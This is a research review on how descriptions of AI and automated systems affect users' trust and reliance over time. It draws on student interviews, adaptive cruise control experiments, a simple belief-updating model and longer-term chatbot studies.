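People's opinion of an AI may also have little to do with how often they use it. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI, sometimes with the labels swapped, and talked about where they go for help.

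Students said they trusted teaching assistants, who know the subject and have seen where students struggle, but often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They distrusted AI because it makes things up and reasons poorly, yet they used it heavily. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another admitted to using it more than was probably wise, because nobody was there to judge.

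This makes sense if trust depends mainly on how good someone expects the answers to be, while the choice of whom to ask also depends on how much trouble it is to ask. Suppose a student thinks a teaching assistant would be right 95% of the time and a chatbot 75% of the time. Asking the assistant means waiting until Thursday and perhaps feeling stupid, so she asks the chatbot. If a warning lowers her estimate of the chatbot to 65%, she trusts it less but will probably still ask it tonight, because otherwise she would stay stuck.

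Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may be independent in education, but eight interviews can't establish that. The students found AI less trustworthy than human helpers but easier to use, which doesn't tell us whether a student who came to trust AI more would use it more. The larger studies of dermatologists and of people answering trivia questions found that trust and reliance are correlated, though sometimes only weakly.

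"Reliance" also means something different in these interviews, where students described how often they turned to AI. Most experiments measure whether people accept its answers. Someone can consult a chatbot every night and still check everything it writes, and the student who enjoyed not being judged also mentioned checking its answers in private. Heavy use combined with low trust could therefore be sensible, but the interviews can't show whether it was, because the researchers had only the students' own accounts of their habits.

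If students use AI because it is convenient and they are embarrassed to ask a person for help, warnings about its accuracy may make them more careful with its answers without making them use it less. Pal and colleagues suggest making it easier to ask people for help, for instance through anonymous channels, and having the AI draft questions that students could take to a teaching assistant.

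## How long the effect of a description lasts

A student who asks a chatbot for help every night soon has hundreds of answers to judge it by, and what she read about it on the first day may stop mattering. Most framing experiments can't show whether this happens, because the researchers describe an AI, watch people use it for about an hour, and never contact them again.

According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), most of the wider research on AI-assisted decisions also tests interventions within a single session, so it cannot show whether the effects persist. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) distinguishes initial trust, which people form before or soon after they start using a system, from trust based on experience, which develops with repeated use. An experiment with one short session mostly measures initial trust.

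The best long test of descriptions used cars, not chatbots.

### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at the driver's chosen speed and slows it to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. In 2013 Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems of Chemnitz University of Technology published an experiment in which drivers read different descriptions of one such system. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, gives more results.

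The experiment had 51 drivers in three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description that included the problems they would meet. The second read an idealised description that left those problems out, and the third read warnings about problems that never occurred. All the drivers then used the same system to drive the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks.

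Beggiato and Krems used questionnaires to measure the drivers' mental models, trust and acceptance of the system. They measured attention by giving drivers a visual task to do at the wheel and counting how much of it the drivers completed, since a driver who expects trouble is likely to put the task aside and watch the road.

| | Correct description | Problems left out | False problems added |
|---|---|---|---|
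| Mental model | Served as the benchmark | Moved towards the correct group's | Moved towards the correct group's |
| Trust and acceptance | Rose steadily | Fell steadily, with no recovery | Rose steadily from a lower start |
| Attention | Put the task aside before trouble arose | Did so only after meeting a problem once | Became less watchful by the second drive |

The idealised description affected drivers' trust in the system for longer than it affected their understanding of it. Drivers who read it came to understand the system much as the correctly informed drivers did, and they learned when to look up. But their trust, which had started slightly higher, kept falling. The correctly informed drivers met the same problems in the same car, yet their trust rose after each drive.

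This is a better test of overselling than Khadpe and colleagues' travel bot study, because the system fell short of its description, while the travel bot exceeded even the high expectations. People judged the system more harshly over time, consistent with a contrast effect.

The results are uncertain because each group had only 17 people. The finding of "no recovery" also covers only three drives, or 168 km. Trust can recover from a failure if the system then works well for long enough, but these drivers drove the same track each time and met the same kinds of situation again. A fourth, trouble-free drive might have restored some of their trust.

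Beggiato concludes that failures need not damage trust if drivers know about them in advance, and that more information is better in the long run. The experiment supports the first conclusion well. The second is harder to accept without limits, because the drivers who read false warnings had to use the system. They started with less trust and regained it by driving. A customer who reads a long list of problems can leave the system switched off, so she never gets the experience that might change her mind.

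### Warnings that experience never confirms

The false warnings faded from drivers' mental models because the problems never appeared. That was harmless in the simulator, but a true warning about a rare problem might fade for the same reason.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 drivers with no experience of adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drove the same real-road route ten times within two months. Limitations that the drivers had read about but did not encounter tended to disappear from their mental models.

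A driver can't tell from their own experience whether a warning about a rare problem is true. If the problem occurs on one trip in 200, about 90% of drivers (0.995²⁰) will make 20 trips without encountering it. Those trips would give them evidence that the manual exaggerates, even though its warning is true.

Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of the system's limitations from time to time, though neither study tested reminders. The argument for reminders is stronger for these drivers than for users of companion chatbots, because the drivers had started to forget what they had read in the manual.

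The road study also shows how quickly opinions settle when the description is accurate. Trust, acceptance and learning all followed the power law of learning, under which each doubling of practice produces about the same proportional change. Going from one drive to two therefore changes them about as much as going from five to ten. All three were stable after the fifth drive, or 185 km and three and a half hours of driving, and none declined later. Everyone had read the same manual, so the study can't show how long the effect of an inaccurate description would have lasted.

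### Drivers who don't learn from experience

Aldugom, Izen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors* and found that using adaptive cruise control improves people's mental models of it, even if they started with inaccurate information. The improvement is clearest when drivers encounter the unusual situations that the system can't handle. A few hours on a fixed route may teach people more about the system than years of ordinary driving.

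Many owners evidently don't encounter their system's limits, or don't notice them. Aldugom and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which 99% of users were unaware that their system did not recognise stationary vehicles. They also cite a 2021 study in which owners tended to overestimate what the system could do and did not necessarily know more about it than people who had never owned one. Careful driving may be part of the reason, because a driver who brakes as soon as they see a stopped lorry never finds out that the car would not have braked.

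Trust ratings don't always show whether people know a system's limits. In a 2009 study that the review describes, drivers reported high trust whether or not they knew the limits, but those who didn't know them, or weren't sure, were more likely to use the system when tired or on curvy roads.

Even obvious failures don't always lower trust. In *Designer Driving*, Kazi, Stanton and colleagues had 15 students drive a simulator with adaptive cruise control for five minutes a day over ten days. The system always worked for one group, failed on half the days for another, and failed every day for the rest. When it failed, the car suddenly accelerated after passing 50 mph. Trust rose among students whose system always worked. Students whose system failed every day rated their trust "moderate" on all ten days.

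Kazi and colleagues conclude that these students trusted the system too much. That may be right, but the measure was poor. The trust score was the average of ten ratings, one of which was how confident the student felt in their own rating. A student who was certain the system was useless would have scored high on that item. "Moderate" was also the middle of the scale, where people may settle when they don't know what to answer. With so few students in each group, the researchers found a clear difference between the groups on only one of the ten days.

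All the students had read the same manual, so two of the groups had in effect read an idealised description. Their trust did not fall as it did in Beggiato and Krems's experiment, and the samples are too small to show why.

### A simple model of how a description wears off

The following arithmetic illustrates how long the effect of a description might last. It is not a result from any framing experiment.

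Suppose that people treat a description as if they had already seen the AI give *k* answers. After they see *n* real answers, their estimate of its accuracy is:

estimate = (*k* × first estimate + number of right answers) ÷ (*k* + *n*)

Suppose two people use the same AI, which is right 80% of the time. One has read that it is 90% accurate and the other that it is 65% accurate, and each gives the description they read as much weight as ten answers (*k* = 10).

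| Real answers seen | Told 90% | Told 65% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| 10 (8 right) | 85% | 72.5% | 12.5 points |
| 90 (72 right) | 81% | 78.5% | 2.5 points |

Both people see the same number of right answers, so subtracting one estimate from the other cancels that number and leaves a gap of *k* × first gap ÷ (*k* + *n*). The gap has halved by the time each person has seen as many answers as the description was worth, and then it shrinks more and more slowly.

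The more a user believes the description, the larger *k* is. If the description were worth 50 answers instead of ten, a gap of 8.9 points would remain after 90 answers. If it is worth only ten, but the user sees the same claim in an advertisement after every ten answers and treats it as new evidence each time, the gap never falls below 12.5 points.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people with a formula of this kind. They had 240 Americans do ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning tasks and ten questions about pictures, with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on pictures. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

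The researchers found each person's *k* by asking what the person would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Under the formula, the difference between the two beliefs is 1 ÷ (*k* + 1), so someone who would say 75% after a right answer and 65% after a wrong one has a *k* of 9. When people gave unusable replies, the researchers mostly assumed a *k* of 10.

People changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as fast as the formula requires. If the two people in the table closed half as much of the distance at every step, about 18 of the 25 points would remain after ten answers and about 8 after 90. The effect of a description could therefore last much longer than the formula predicts.

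Half speed is an average, and people differed in how they learned. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers reanalysed the data and found that people kept exactly the same estimate on 67.3% of trials. When people changed their estimate, they moved it by close to the amount the formula requires. Some people never changed their estimates, so they began and ended a task about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, while the others had come to within about 21 points by the end.

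Some people who never moved the slider may still have changed their minds slightly. But the finding matters for measuring how a description's effect wears off. If the average gap between two groups halves, everyone may have moved halfway, or half of the people may have stopped believing the description entirely while the other half still believe it.

### Why trust didn't follow the formula

The drivers' mental models converged in the cruise-control experiment, which fits the formula well. All three groups drove with the same system, so the evidence gradually outweighed what they had read. Trust among the drivers who read false warnings also fits, since it started low and rose.

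The formula fits poorly for the drivers who read the idealised description. It predicts that their trust should fall quickly at first and then level off near that of the correctly informed drivers. Their trust did lose its small initial lead, but it kept falling while the other group's kept rising. The formula can't account for this reversal, because it only allows a gap between two groups to shrink.

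Beggiato's explanation is that revising a mental model takes effort, and that the more effort people have to make, the less they trust the system. But the drivers who read false warnings also had to revise their mental models, and their trust rose. Perhaps it takes little effort to forget a problem that never appears. It seems at least as likely that trust depends on whether the system turns out better or worse than described.

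An unexpected failure is also evidence about the description. If a booklet left out one problem, it may have left out others, so the driver no longer knows which situations are safe. The same failure gives a driver who read the correct booklet more reason to trust it, because the car did what the booklet said it would. If this explanation is right, trust depends on how predictable a system's failures are as well as how many there are, and a company that hides a weakness makes its other claims less credible. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A researcher could do so by telling some drivers that the booklet came from an unrelated company and seeing whether they lost less trust in the car.

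### When experience can't correct a belief

In the formula, *n* counts only the answers that a user finds out were right or wrong. If someone asks a chatbot 100 questions and checks five of the answers, *n* is 5, and under the formula 16.7 of the original 25 points would remain. Biswas and colleagues showed people the correct answer after every trial. They argue that many real uses offer similar feedback, since people can run code or look up a citation. But people often ask for advice or a summary because they don't want to do the work themselves. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot that was always wrong kept persuading people when nobody told them the correct answers.

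Unnoticed mistakes are worse than unchecked answers, because users may count them as successes. Suppose that an AI is right 70% of the time and a user spots only a third of its mistakes. Out of 100 answers, she notices 10 mistakes, misses 20 and counts 90 successes. With enough use, her estimate will approach 90% whichever description she read at the start. A researcher who compared the two descriptions would find that the gap between their readers' estimates had closed, and might conclude that experience had corrected people's beliefs, when it had left everyone overconfident.

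Something like this may have happened to the drivers in Singer and Jenness's road study, who expected more of the car after an easy trip.

A belief can also protect itself by changing how someone uses a system. A person who reads that a chatbot is useless may never open it, and then *n* stays at zero. Neither Beggiato and Krems's experiment nor that of Biswas and colleagues could show this, because participants saw how the system performed whether they wanted its help or not. Even people who chose to answer a question themselves saw what the AI would have said. Outside the laboratory, unfavourable descriptions may therefore last longer than favourable ones. An enthusiast keeps using the system and has a chance to discover its faults, whereas a sceptic who stays away learns nothing. (The feedback loop that Pataranutaporn and colleagues propose would be another case, if it exists.)

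Beliefs about an AI's motives may be the hardest to correct. A user can find out that a chatbot gave the wrong date, but she can't tell from any single reply whether it cares about her, so more use may strengthen her belief without testing it.

In other cases, people may notice the mistakes and keep using the AI. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of people's everyday lives, found that people suddenly began to use and value conversational AI much more early on, because it let them do things they couldn't do before. After that, the AI's failures seemed to have little effect on how much they valued it. Like the students who distrusted AI and used it at two in the morning, these users may have known quite well that it made mistakes, which is different from holding a false belief that never gets corrected.

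### Studies that follow chatbot users for weeks

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people different descriptions of the same chatbot and measured their beliefs again days or weeks later. Chen and colleagues found some sign that people attributed less to language models after using a model's answers, but only within one session. Several longer studies partly match this design.

The largest study is by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The team included Pataranutaporn and Maes, who also worked on the caring-or-manipulative experiment. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with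 other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. People who trusted it more were also more emotionally dependent on it.

The experiment varied the chatbot's voice and the topic, not its description, so it can't show how long the effect of a description lasts. It does give a reason to doubt that a sentence read on the first day would change someone's loneliness a month later, since a different voice in every conversation had no detectable effect. A description could still go on affecting what people think of a chatbot without affecting how lonely they are. The link between trust and dependence doesn't establish that a flattering description could make people dependent by raising their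 trust, because the researchers did not assign trust at random. People who were becoming dependent may have come to trust the chatbot for that reason.

Trust can rise in the first hour and fall with later use, or the reverse. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who learned about GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, in a lecture and then used it over a longer period.

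| Change in students' trust | After the lecture | After extended use |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| Stayed the same | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Fell | 16.9% | 36.6% |

Trust rose after the lecture, but more than a third of students later lost some of it, which a study that ended with the lecture would have missed. Programmers can often see whether code works, so experience should correct first impressions in this kind of task. No group heard a different lecture, so the figures don't show how much the lecture contributed.

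Experience with an AI doesn't change everyone's opinion in the same way. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people talked for a month with a chatbot called Day. Their average agreement that an AI could be a friend rose from 2.73 to 3.05. Three people went from disagreeing to agreeing, but two went from disagreeing to disagreeing strongly. With only 22 people and no comparison between descriptions, the small average rise is weak evidence about framing, but the spread suggests that a month with the same chatbot can strengthen opposite opinions. In Kahr and others' field study of logistics professionals, described in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, experts came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its imperfections.

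Adding a later measurement to a framing experiment would not be hard. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers held one session of about 55 minutes. Two weeks later, they emailed participants a three-minute questionnaire that asked them to judge the same eight immoral acts again. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) has questions that would suit the machine, tool and companion videos. Participants rated each week whether an AI assistant was more like a tool or a friend. At the end, or a month after a single session, they said how conscious AI assistants seem and, separately, whether they think AI assistants really are conscious. These researchers varied what the AI did, not how they described it, but the same questions could follow a description.

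A short questionnaire would still not measure reliance. To do that, researchers would have to give people new questions after a few weeks, have the AI answer some of them incorrectly, and record how much each person had used the AI in between.

### From cars to chatbots

The cruise-control results should apply best to chatbot tasks in which mistakes are visible. If a company describes a coding assistant as flawless and the code keeps crashing, programmers will probably learn within days what it can do, and they may trust it less than if the company had been honest. The results are much weaker evidence about medical advice, where a patient may never learn that an answer was wrong, or about a chatbot's motives.

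Drivers in these studies were also beginners. According to *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), many studies of adaptive cruise control have used people who had never driven with it. Most chatbot users today, by contrast, have seen many answers from similar products. In the formula, if someone has already seen 200 answers and thinks a new chatbot is much like the old ones, her estimate would differ by only 1.2 points between the two descriptions, instead of 25. A description should matter more if it persuades her to set aside what she has learned because the product is something new, which gives companies a reason to describe every release that way.

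Unlike cruise control, a chatbot does many jobs and may be good at some and bad at others. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people carried their beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although its accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. Experience with one task can therefore correct a user's beliefs about that task while distorting their beliefs about others. A user who finds that a chatbot's grammar is excellent may trust its legal advice more, without having checked any.

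The system may also change. Beggiato and Krems kept the cruise control identical for six weeks, so everything the drivers learned about it stayed true. But a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and the hundred answers a user has already seen are then evidence only about the old model. If she doesn't know about the change, she will keep using those answers to judge the chatbot, and an accurate description of the new model would be more useful than her experience.
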